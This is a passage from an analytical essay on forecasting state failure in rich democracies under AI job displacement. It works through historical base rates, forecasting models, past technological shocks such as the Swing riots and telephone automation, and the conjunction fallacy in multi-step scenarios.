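Rich democracies have also had very few of the milder episodes. Eighteen countries in western and northern Europe, North America, Australasia and Japan were already democracies in 1955, had more than half a million people and are rich today. Up to 2003, the list records two onsets in these countries, neither of which led to state failure. In 1958 France's Fourth Republic gave way to Charles de Gaulle during an army revolt in Algeria, and in 1971 the conflict in Northern Ireland became an ethnic war.

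The choice of these 18 countries is debatable. Greece, Israel, Uruguay and Chile also held competitive elections in the 1950s and are rich today. Each has one episode on the list, so adding them triples the number of onsets.

| Reference class | Cases | Country-years | Yearly rate | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability onsets, all countries, 1955–2003 | 141 | about 7,500 | 1.9% | 44% |
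| State collapses, all countries, 1960–2007 | 17 | about 7,500 | 0.23% | 7% |
| Instability onsets, 18 rich democracies, 1955–2003 | 2 | 882 | 0.23% | 7% |
| The same, with Greece, Israel, Uruguay and Chile | 6 | 1,078 | 0.56% | 15% |
| State collapses, 18 rich democracies, 1955–2025 | 0 | 1,278 | ? | ? |

Of the four added countries, only Israel was arguably rich when its episode began. Leaving out the others makes sense if wealth protects a state. But a list of countries that are rich today is biased towards those that avoided disaster, since a country that collapsed in the 1970s would probably not be rich now. Starting in 1955 also leaves out Germany's wartime occupation of much of Europe and the collapse of the German state in 1945.

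Research on democratic breakdown is consistent with the table. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975. Daniel Treisman argued from historical data in 2023 that rich and long-established democracies seldom break down, and that the danger to American democracy was much lower than many of his colleagues feared. This pattern is not a law, however. In 2020 V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy, although it was a high-income member of the European Union. The Hungarian state kept working throughout, so the case is relevant to the safety of democracy in rich countries but hardly to state failure.

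### Estimating a rate from no cases

The last row of the table matters most for the worked pathway, and it shows no failures in 1,278 country-years. That doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* country-years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). Here the limit is 0.23 per cent a year, or 7 per cent over 30 years. The record can't exclude a risk that high, but the limit isn't a best estimate of the risk.

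Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for making a best guess, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. This gives an annual rate of 1/1,280, or about 2.3 per cent over 30 years. Another common method adds half a failure and half a success, which gives 1.2 per cent over 30 years.

A third option is to combine the rich democracies' record with evidence from states of all kinds, which collapsed at a rate of about one per 440 country-years. A forecaster who gives this wider class the weight of one collapse adds one collapse and 440 country-years to the rich democracies' record, for a total of one collapse in 1,718 country-years. That is a risk of 0.058 per cent a year, or 1.7 per cent over 30 years. The weight is a judgement, and raising it to three collapses doubles the 30-year figure to 3.4 per cent.

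All these methods treat the 1,278 country-years as independent trials, but the 18 countries traded with each other, most were American allies, and they lived through the same 71 years. The record is long if the main danger to a state is a shock that hits one country at a time, but if the main danger is a shock that hits all of them together, it covers little more than two 30-year periods, and surviving those is weak evidence about the next. AI could easily be a shared shock, so the low figures deserve less confidence than the number of country-years suggests.

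### What the Task Force's model measures

A model can replace the average with an estimate for each country. Goldstone and colleagues had usable data for 117 onsets and their matched stable countries, all from two years before the onset. They tried dozens of possible causes and kept four:

- the type of regime;
- infant mortality, compared with the world average that year;
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have major armed conflicts;
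- whether the state discriminates heavily against a minority.

Regime type was by far the strongest predictor of instability. Partial democracies with factionalism were most at risk, with about 37 times the odds of instability of full autocracies. In these countries, elections decide who rules, but polarised blocs pursue their own narrow interests and won't compromise, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s and Thailand before its 2006 coup. Partial autocracies, and partial democracies without factionalism, had about six times the odds of full autocracies. Full democracies didn't differ significantly from full autocracies.

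The model correctly classified just over 80 per cent of both onsets and stable cases. Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a complicated model with different causes for different kinds of crisis, and were surprised that four variables did so well.

Recession, inflation and public debt added nothing significant once the four variables were in the model. That counts somewhat against the worked pathway, where a debt crisis is the turning point. It doesn't rule the pathway out, since a long shortage of money could first polarise politics, and the danger would then appear in the model as a change in regime type.

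Lambach and colleagues did find a role for money when they compared their 15 collapses with 15 similar fragile states that had survived a crisis. Falling government revenue, combined with political groups that had their own armed wings, was enough to set eight of the collapses apart, including those of Somalia and Afghanistan. Falling revenue alone was not enough. In the worked pathway, the government loses plenty of revenue, but no party has a militia when step 4 ends in 2043, so the pathway's author would have to explain where the armed groups in step 6 come from. Deserting police and army units could be the source, though in the historical cases armed politics was usually part of the path to collapse and not merely a result of it.

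Lambach and colleagues couldn't use ordinary regression because they had so few cases that some variables, or combinations of them, perfectly separated the collapses from the other cases. They looked instead for combinations of yes-or-no conditions. This method suits small numbers of cases, but coding a single case differently could change the result.

### Most alarms are false

Even at 80 per cent accuracy, the share of alarms that are right depends on how common onsets are. In the matched sample, a quarter of the cases were onsets because the researchers chose three stable countries for each one. In the world as a whole, onsets make up 1.9 per cent. The table shows the results at both rates, assuming 80 per cent accuracy for onsets and stable cases alike.

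| | Matched sample | All country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 400 | 1,000 |
| Onsets | 100 | 19 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 15 |
| False alarms | 60 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 57% | 7% |

The model is equally good in both columns. In the second there are simply far more stable countries to be wrong about.

Goldstone and colleagues' own test agrees closely with this. They forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using a model re-estimated with only the data from earlier years. Of 21 onsets, 18 came in the fifth of countries with the highest scores. That fifth also contained 233 country-years without an onset, so only 7 per cent of the alarms were right. A country outside it had a 0.3 per cent risk in a given year. The model is therefore much better at identifying safe countries than at picking out the next crisis.

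*Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone, 2008) reports that roughly 90 per cent of countries in the highest tenth of risk scores had a crisis within two years. This figure has the same problem as the previous one because it comes from the matched samples. In the 1995–2004 test, which covered nearly every country without an ongoing conflict, the highest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11 per cent.

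False alarms are a worse problem for predictions of state collapse. If a model of collapse were also 80 per cent accurate, and collapses happened in 0.23 per cent of country-years, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right. Anyone who says that a rich democracy shows "the warning signs of state failure" should also say how many countries have shown those signs without failing.

### The model gets old

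In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) tested the Goldstone model over other periods. Its accuracy varied a great deal and was highest in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. It did relatively poorly in more recent years. Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 don't account for the whole decline, although they broke out in autocracies, which the model rates as fairly safe. The researchers also found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings and with the one behind Hegre's 2013 projections of armed conflict. They conclude that the drivers of instability change over time.

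Another problem with the Goldstone model is that its measure of discrimination has not been updated since 2009, as Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. They built a replacement model from regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis. They also found that training such a model on more than about 16 or 17 years of data brought no clear improvement.

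Baillie and colleagues judged their model by a score that averages the share of correct alarms over every possible threshold for raising one. For forecasts one year ahead, random guessing would score about 0.02. The model scored 0.11 for the years up to 1999 and 0.08 for later years, which were not used to train it. They think the drop could be due to chance. In both periods the model did several times better than guessing, but most of its alarms were wrong.

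Newer systems forecast over shorter periods and update more often. ViEWS, a project led by Hegre at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for whole countries and, in some regions, for small squares on a map. But conflict deaths are not the same as state failure. Ukraine has suffered enormous losses since 2022 and still has a working government, while a state that stopped paying and policing without much fighting would barely affect the forecasts. Such a system would also be of little use for a peaceful rich country before step 5 of the worked pathway, because its forecast would be close to zero every month.

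None of these models can predict which countries will be at risk in 2050, because they need each country's regime type and infant mortality from two years earlier, and nobody knows what those will be in 2048. The overall frequency of state failure has changed less than the models have. Baillie and colleagues count 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years between 1976 and 2017, or 2.0 per cent, almost the same as the 1.9 per cent for 1955–2003. Some agreement is inevitable because the two periods overlap by 28 years. Still, for a 30-year forecast, the average rate in a sensible reference class is probably safer than a detailed model, provided the forecaster gives it a wide margin of error.

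### Does AI make the old rate irrelevant?

Some people think AI makes all these figures useless. If governments stop depending on their citizens' labour, records from before 2026 may describe a kind of state that is disappearing. This objection seems to apply especially to the low failure rate for rich democracies, because much of their stability may have depended on well-paid work and the taxes on it.

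The usual reply is that every generation has said this about its own technology. Nuclear weapons, television, computers and the internet all arrived or spread during the period the Task Force covers, and instability still began in about 2 per cent of country-years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

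Both sides can claim support from the forecasting research. Bowlsby and colleagues' results show that the causes of instability can shift within a decade, even without anything as disruptive as advanced AI. That doesn't mean instability becomes more common, and its rate hardly changed. However, none of the technologies cited in the reply replaced a large share of cognitive work in a few years, so their harmlessness is poor evidence about a technology that does. It is better evidence about the slower kind of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

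Baillie and colleagues have data on many rich democracies and several rich autocracies, but no rich factional democracies, so they warn against using the model to predict what would happen in one. If AI left a wealthy country with bitterly divided politics and weakened elections, the data wouldn't cover that combination. A gap like this is a much stronger argument that the old rate is irrelevant than the claim that AI changes everything.

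A forecaster can give weight to both views. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI breaks the old pattern, and that a rich democracy would then have a 20 per cent chance of failing within 30 years. If the pattern holds, she uses the 1.7 per cent estimated above. Her forecast is 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 1.7, or about 3.5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of a break at 50 per cent and keeps the other figures gets about 11 per cent. The two can then discuss how likely a break is and what evidence would change their estimates, although neither has any past cases from which to estimate the 20 per cent.

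### Adjusting the rate

Goldstone recommends combining a statistical estimate with an expert's knowledge of the country, as long as the expert states the causal relationships and makes precise forecasts. One way to do this is by analogy, for instance by asking how closely Iran in 2008 resembled Russia in 1916. The analyst has to show that the likeness is more than superficial. An analyst might compare the invented country with the Soviet Union in 1991 because both were short of money and had lost prestige. But the most important factor in the Soviet case was that the republics already had their own governments, ready to take over, and the analogy omits this factor unless the invented country's regions have them too.

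For the invented country, the starting rate is 0.058 per cent a year, or 1.7 per cent for the 29 years from 2026 to 2055. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that job losses and unpaid benefits will turn the country into a factional partial democracy for the last ten of those years. Goldstone and colleagues found that the odds of instability are about 14 times as high in such a regime as in a full democracy. Applying that factor to one-fifth of the risk in the last ten years raises the forecast from 1.7 to 3.2 per cent.

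The factor of 14 is the weakest part of this calculation. It is based on instability in general, not collapse, and mostly on much poorer countries. Even for those countries it is imprecise, because the 95 per cent range for factional regimes' odds of instability runs from about 13 to 101 times those of full autocracies. But the adjustment has a stated reason and a source, so a critic can replace the factor or the one-in-five chance and see how the result changes.

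The forecaster must also avoid adjusting twice for the same thing. If lost revenue matters because it divides the elite, a single adjustment should cover both revenue and factionalism. The forecaster should not lower the risk further for the country's wealth either, because the starting rate already comes mainly from rich countries.

The calculation can also be run in reverse to check someone else's claim. Suppose an author gives the invented country a 15 per cent chance of failing by 2055. The yearly risk must then average 0.56 per cent, about ten times the starting rate. If the danger begins only after the default in 2043, the risk must average about 1.3 per cent a year over the remaining 12 years. That is 22 times the starting rate, and more than five times the rate at which states of every kind, including the poorest, collapsed between 1960 and 2007. A yearly risk of 1.3 per cent may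 be a fair estimate for a country that has already defaulted and whose police have begun to desert, but the overall chance is then 15 per cent only if the country is certain to reach that point.

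## What did earlier technological shocks do to states?

The base rates above cover states that failed for any reason. A narrower reference class consists of eight cases in which machines or cheap imports destroyed a great deal of paid work within two or three generations. Several of these losses led to riots and one came shortly before a revolution, but none of the states failed.

| Shock | Who lost work, and how fast | Unrest | What the state did |
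|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines, England, 1811–16 | Knitters and cloth finishers, over a decade or two | About 1,000 knitting frames broken in the first year | Sent up to 12,000 troops |
| Power looms, Britain, 1830–50 | Handloom weavers, from about 240,000 to 40,000 | Loom-breaking had already begun in 1826 | Sent troops |
| Threshing machines, England, 1830–32 | Farm labourers, at a job worth up to half their winter income | More than 3,000 incidents | Sent troops, then reformed Parliament |
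| Machine-made cloth, Prussia, 1844 | Silesian handloom weavers, over several decades | A revolt by several thousand weavers | Sent troops, who killed 11 people |
| Farm machinery, United States, 1900–70 | Farming's share of workers fell from 41 to 4 per cent | Farm strikes in the early 1930s | Subsidised farmers |
| Dial telephones, United States, 1920–40 | Young women's operator jobs fell by 50–80 per cent in each converted city | No riots | Little |
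| Shipping containers, Britain, 1967–89 | Dockers, from over 50,000 to under 10,000 | National dock strikes | Declared a state of emergency in 1972 to protect supplies |
| Chinese imports, United States, 1999–2011 | Up to 2.4 million jobs | Polarised voting | Paid more benefits |

### When workers broke the machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the name of a mythical General Ludd. In Yorkshire, cloth finishers attacked new shearing frames that did their job. In Nottinghamshire, knitting frames were an old technology, and knitters broke the frames of employers who used them to make shoddy goods at low pay. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and 17 men were hanged at York the following January. Britain was also at war with Napoleon, a trade blockade had closed export markets, and harvests were poor, so it is hard to say how much of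 the unrest the machines caused.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, come much closer to an answer for the riots of 1830. In 1786 Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks, but few farmers bought one before 1810. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without.

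This comparison could mislead if, for example, farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which was harder to grow on England's heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer before. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

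The size of the effect is less certain. The soil-based estimate is more than six extra riots for each recorded machine, but the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and published advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine, each machine in use would account for less than one extra riot.

The riots also had causes besides machines. The harvest was bad, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. The encyclopedia article *Captain Swing*, named after the rioters' mythical leader, adds that about 250,000 soldiers and sailors had come home after Waterloo in 1815 and were competing for rural work. Caprettini and Voth find more unrest in parishes that had apparently sent more men to the war. They lacked the data to control for anger over poor relief or for Irish immigration.

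Labourers who had other ways to earn a living were less likely to riot. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These results are more tentative, because the soil method doesn't work well in smaller samples.

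The army ended the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though most of the condemned men escaped execution. Two years later Parliament extended the vote to many middle-class men, and Caprettini and Voth cite research that links this reform to the riots. Farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884. The government was never close to losing control of the country, partly because 86 per cent of parishes had no riot.

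Prussia came closer to a breakdown. In 1844, Silesian weavers attacked merchants who had cut their pay while machine-made British cloth was underselling theirs. In March 1848, a revolution in Berlin drove out the king's troops and forced him to promise a constitution. By November his army had retaken the city. Failed harvests and demands for political rights did far more to cause the revolution than competition from machines, and the Prussian state kept working throughout.

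### Work that disappeared more quietly

Farm machinery removed a much larger share of a country's work than any textile machine, but did so over 70 years. Much of the adjustment happened between generations, as farmers' children took jobs in towns. The worst unrest came in the early 1930s, when farmers blocked roads to force up prices and disrupted auctions of foreclosed farms. They were mostly protesting debt and low crop prices, not tractors. The federal government began paying subsidies, and by the end of the decade it had a much larger role in farming.

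In the early 1900s, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, then the largest American employer, replaced operators with automatic switches across more than half of the national network. It converted one city or exchange at a time, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) could compare converted cities with others of similar size. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a conversion and stayed down. These jobs had provided about 2 per cent of employment for women of that age.

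Young women in later cohorts were as likely to have a job as before. More of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers, at similar or slightly lower pay. In a later version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross add that some of the growth was in new categories of work. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for the extra workers.

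The women who already worked as operators did worse, though their losses posed no danger to the state. Many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees posted on a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. By the second census, ten years later, operators from converted cities were less likely than similar women elsewhere to be working, and those with jobs were more likely to have moved into lower-paid occupations.

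### Imports from China

Competition from China was a trade shock, but like automation, it removed particular kinds of work from particular places, and economists have studied it closely. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks American workers and local labour markets from 2000 to 2019. The most exposed areas lost factory jobs permanently, but after 2010 they added more than enough other jobs to replace them. On average, the exposed workers did not recover. Few moved away, and many stopped working or took lower-paid jobs. Most of the new jobs were in services such as shops, restaurants, health care and schools, and they went disproportionately to women, graduates, members of ethnic minorities and immigrants. As with the telephone operators, newcomers adapted more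 easily than the people who lost their jobs.

Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs than some other countries because they were selling more to China, while some Japanese regions gained jobs by importing cheap parts. These differences resemble the one between countries that sell AI and countries that only buy it.

Autor and colleagues also cite research showing that import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services. This supports the link between lost work and lost revenue in the worked pathway. But struggling American towns can draw on federal support, and people in the areas most exposed to import competition received more government benefits. The invented country in the pathway would have to rely on lenders and neighbouring countries instead.

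Voters reacted as well. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) compares congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure to Chinese imports. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose by 13 percentage points more in the district with higher exposure. Where non-Hispanic whites were a minority, exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 points. Moderate Democrats lost the most in both cases.

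These effects look larger than the change in opinion behind them. In congressional elections, exposure had no clear effect on the Republican share of the vote, and the party seems to have gained seats by winning close races. In the 2016 presidential election, the same difference in exposure raised Donald Trump's share of the vote by about one percentage point. Several of these estimates are statistically borderline, and the researchers call their evidence "strong though not definitive". The results suggest that a job shock can make politics more polarised, which is part of what Goldstone and colleagues mean by factionalism. They don't show that it weakens elections or makes police and soldiers disobey.

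### What eight survivals are worth

Eight survivals and no failures give an upper limit of 31 per cent on the failure rate, by the method used above for the rich democracies, because 0.69⁸ is about 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record is compatible with nearly one state in three failing under such a shock. The rule of succession, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary survival, gives a best guess of 10 per cent. Adding only half of each gives 5.6 per cent. With so few real cases, the estimate depends largely on the imaginary ones. Bringing the upper limit below 5 per cent would take 59 survivals and no failures.

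Eight probably overstates the number of independent cases, because four are British and three are American. If each of the three states counts as one case, the upper limit rises to 63 per cent and the rule of succession gives 20 per cent.

The record also provides little evidence on whether shocks raise the risk of collapse at all. Suppose each shock lasted 20 years and each state had a baseline risk of 0.23 per cent a year, the worldwide rate of state collapse between 1960 and 2007. The chance of all eight states surviving would be 69 per cent if the shocks made no difference, 48 per cent if they doubled the risk and 16 per cent if they multiplied it by five. The survival of all eight is therefore some evidence against a fivefold increase but almost none against a doubling.

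The cases are also biased towards states that survived. Caprettini and Voth could study the 1830 riots because English newspapers and courts kept good records, and Feigenbaum and Gross could use complete American censuses. A collapsing state stops taking censuses, and its archives may burn, so economists have less data to study.

Nineteenth-century China shows how much one omitted case can change the estimate. After Britain defeated it in the First Opium War, China opened more ports in the 1840s, and trade moved from Canton to Shanghai. Porters and boatmen on the old routes lost their work, and some joined the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64. Historians also blame the rebellion on hunger, ethnic conflict, corruption and a new religious movement. The rebels held Nanjing for 11 years, and perhaps 20 million people died. The Qing dynasty lost a substantial part of the country but survived until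 1912, so this was not a complete collapse. Counting it as a failure would make one failure in nine cases and raise the rule-of-succession estimate from 10 to 18 per cent.

### Weapons that made and destroyed states

New weapons have done much more harm to states than new machines have. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Gunpowder was one reason for the decline. Cannon could break the walls that had protected minor lords, and modern fortresses and armies cost more than most small states could raise. States that could tax and borrow on a large scale absorbed many that couldn't.

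Outside Europe, the outcome often depended on who could get the weapons. In 1591 a few thousand Moroccan soldiers with firearms defeated the much larger army of Songhai in West Africa, and the empire broke up. In 1898 British and Egyptian forces with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese at Omdurman and lost about 50 men, and the Mahdist state fell. But Ethiopia, which had bought modern rifles, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and kept its independence. In Japan, the arrival of American warships in 1853 helped to discredit the ruling shogunate, which fell in 1868, and the government that replaced it built a far stronger state.

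Most of the losers in these cases were conquered, so another government took over, which usually isn't state failure as defined here. None of the governments fell because their people had lost work. The cases show the danger of falling behind a rival in a militarily useful technology, so they are more relevant to scenarios of geopolitical fracture and compute scarcity than to scenarios of displacement.

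### The printing press

The printing press affected states mainly by spreading ideas, though it also put some scribes out of work. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond uses the press as his main precedent. He accepts that the immediate causes of the English Civil War were complex, but argues that disruptive technology was the larger cause. Cheap print helped religious dissenters find each other and made people more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. The war began in 1642, when the output of English presses was starting to rise steeply.

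Hammond expects AI to be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press" by making it much easier to find information, monitor people and enforce agreements. Private companies could then offer security, schooling and dispute resolution that slow governments can't match. Later in the series, he describes a scenario in which the US government barely adapts. Tax revenue falls in the early 2030s as income moves from labour to capital. After 2040, America "would be a failed state but for its archipelago of micro-jurisdictions", self-governing places that function to varying degrees.

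Historians make a stronger case that the printing press contributed to the Reformation than that it contributed to the fall of governments. Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case in 1979 that printing transformed European religion and science. Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were considerably more likely to be Protestant by 1600, even after he accounted for printers choosing where to settle. But Adrian Johns argued in 1998 that printing had no fixed effects of its own, because even the reliability of a printed book depended on what printers, readers and authorities did.

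In the case of the English Civil War, the political crisis first freed the press, which then made the crisis worse. Charles I ran out of money fighting the Scots and had to summon Parliament, which in 1641 abolished the court that enforced censorship. The flood of pamphlets followed. Hammond dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but by then the war had already started and Parliament was bringing licensing back.

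Goldstone found similar breakdowns in England, the Ottoman Empire and Ming China in the seventeenth century, and explained them by population growth, rising prices and governments short of money. The arrival of printing can't explain why all three states ran into trouble at around the same time, because the Ottomans had hardly any printing in Turkish or Arabic and China had been printing for centuries. Printing may still have made the English crisis more violent.

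Hammond's precedent of the printing press is still useful because it points to a danger that can't be tested against the eight job shocks. AI might weaken a government by changing what people believe and whom they trust, even if employment holds up. But nearly 200 years passed between Gutenberg's press and the English Civil War, and Hammond says the press ultimately helped consolidate the modern nation-state.

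### Does AI belong with these cases?

People who think AI is different usually argue that it will spread faster than earlier machines. The worked pathway does require unusual speed. If 62 per cent of the invented country's workers have cognitive jobs, as in the United States, losing 15 per cent of those jobs in six years means losing about 9 per cent of all jobs, or 1.5 percentage points a year. That is about three times as fast as the largest shock in the table, the decline of American farming, whose share of employment fell by about half a point a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI would take over work more than ten times as fast as farming lost it.

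The usual reply is that organisations have slowed every earlier technology. The threshing machine was over 40 years old when the riots began. Automatic telephone switching dates from the 1880s, and AT&T needed nearly a century to complete the change. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that operators were involved in almost everything the company did, so it had to adapt both the business and the equipment before replacing them. Even then, automation was profitable only in larger markets. Workers may slow a technology too. In an earlier version of the threshing study, Caprettini and Voth (2017) reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots, but this finding is not in the abstract of the published version.

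Hammond answers the argument about organisations by predicting that general AI systems will learn to copy people by watching them work, so companies won't need to redesign a job before automating it. This is most convincing for work already done on a screen. Copying workers doesn't settle who is liable for mistakes, or satisfy customers and regulators who insist on a person. AT&T could also automate slowly because it was close to a monopoly in many cities, whereas a firm with competitors can't wait as long. Adoption will probably be faster than it was for telephone switches, but we can't tell from history how much faster.

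Whether a technology reaches every place at once may matter as much as how fast it spreads overall. AT&T's conversions were sudden, but each affected only one city. An AI company can release a new model to every city on the same day. If many employers then cut staff at the same time, displaced workers will have fewer places to find work. Economists will also find it harder to measure the damage, because they will have no unaffected cities for comparison.

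A stronger argument for treating AI differently is that it may also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to. Collins makes this claim about office work, and Hammond expects it to apply to manual work too once capable robots arrive in the late 2030s. People who would once have become telephone operators became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead, and AI can already do much of the typing and secretarial work. In 1830, the link between threshing machines and riots was much weaker near manufacturing towns, which suggests that such alternatives matter a great deal. If AI closed them off, the cases in which automation caused little unrest would be a poor guide. But in many places the labourers of 1830 also had few alternatives, and the threshing machine created no new skilled jobs for them. They rioted, and the state survived. The claim is therefore a better reason to expect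 unrest than state failure.

The older cases are an especially poor test of the fiscal route to failure. Britain had no income tax between 1816 and 1842, and its government relied mainly on taxing goods. When a farm labourer lost his winter work, his parish paid some poor relief, but the Treasury lost very little. Modern governments tax wages heavily, and in the table only the dockers' and American factory workers' job losses happened entirely under such a system. Both shocks were small compared with the national tax base. The record since 1811 is some evidence that a solvent state can survive angry workers, but it includes no case where displacement removed a large part of a government's income.

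## Why can a detailed chain of events seem likelier than it is?

Adding a step to a pathway can make it more convincing, but never more probable. A chain of events happens only if every event in it happens, so it can't be more probable than its least probable step. If a country has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its army, a story in which it loses revenue, defaults and then loses control of its army has at most a 20 per cent chance of happening, however well the first two events explain the third.

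### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a reader of the worked pathway thinks each of its six steps has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole pathway then has about a 12 per cent chance (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), but the ending may look more likely than not because each step does.

Most of the steps are probably less than 70 per cent likely. The table uses lower conditional probabilities, which are illustrative and don't come from data.

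| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI removes 15 per cent of cognitive jobs | 0.4 | 40% |
| 2. Labour-tax receipts fall by a quarter | 0.4 | 16% |
| 3. A rival bloc restricts chips and cloud services | 0.5 | 8% |
| 4. The state defaults or pays late for a year | 0.4 | 3.2% |
| 5. Some police, army units or regions disobey | 0.2 | 0.64% |
| 6. Central authority collapses | 0.3 | 0.19% |

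The pathway now has about a one in 500 chance (0.19 per cent) of happening. This estimate allows each step to happen at any time after the one before, so the scenario's dates lower it further. If each step that happens has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its deadline, the six deadlines together reduce the pathway's probability to 0.05 per cent.

The invented country's base rate for failure by any route was 1.7 per cent by 2055. The pathway is only one route, so its probability must be lower. An author who accepts that base rate cannot consistently give this pathway 12 per cent.

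### How a cause makes an effect seem likelier

People often judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) named this error the *conjunction fallacy*. In the paper's best-known experiment, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They ranked eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The description makes Linda resemble a feminist, and the students seem to have judged by resemblance.

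A causal link can have the same effect, which matters more for a pathway. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. The average was 2.2 per cent for any flood and 3.1 per cent for the flood with an earthquake. (These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

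Professional forecasters did no better. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, made estimates in two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave an average of 0.47 per cent. The second average was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

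No single forecaster broke the rule, because each saw only one version. Some in the first group may not have thought of Poland. It is reasonable to raise an estimate after learning of a new way a rupture could happen, so the first group's estimates may have been too low, rather than the second group's too high. The two averages still can't both be right, and a reader who sees only the detailed version cannot notice the conflict.

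Another of their experiments supports the idea that the causal link contributes to the error. Students were asked whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer was wrong, but 58 per cent chose it. When the second answer instead combined one man's heart attack with a different, unrelated man being over 55, the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

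Critics have argued that the fallacy comes from the wording. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer claimed that it disappears when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. The blogger Jason Collins recounts the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that asking about frequencies greatly reduced the fallacy. When they asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many men out of 100 instead, only about 25 per cent did.

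Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about the cause of the conjunction fallacy, so in 2001 they tested it together with Barbara Mellers. Asking about frequencies instead of probabilities didn't remove the fallacy on its own, but the fallacy disappeared when they also used clearer phrasing and dropped the unrelated statements from the list. A preregistered replication with 1,032 people, published in 2021, found the fallacy again for Linda but not for James, a second character from the 2001 study. The fallacy is therefore real but sensitive to how researchers ask the question. Neither study repeated the experiment on professional forecasters, the one closest to a political scenario.

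The frequency wording is still worth using because it makes the chance of collapse harder for most people to overestimate. The table implies that out of 1,000 countries like the invented one, 400 lose the jobs, 160 also lose the revenue, 80 face the restrictions, 32 default, about six see their forces disobey and about two collapse.

### When the possibilities add up to 158 per cent

Imagining many scenarios instead of one can also distort estimates. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. He put some of these experts through a scenario exercise on whether Canada would break up. According to Jason Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1.0, as they should. When Tetlock split the outcomes into detailed branches, with different election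 results, referendums, economic downturns and levels of hostility, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

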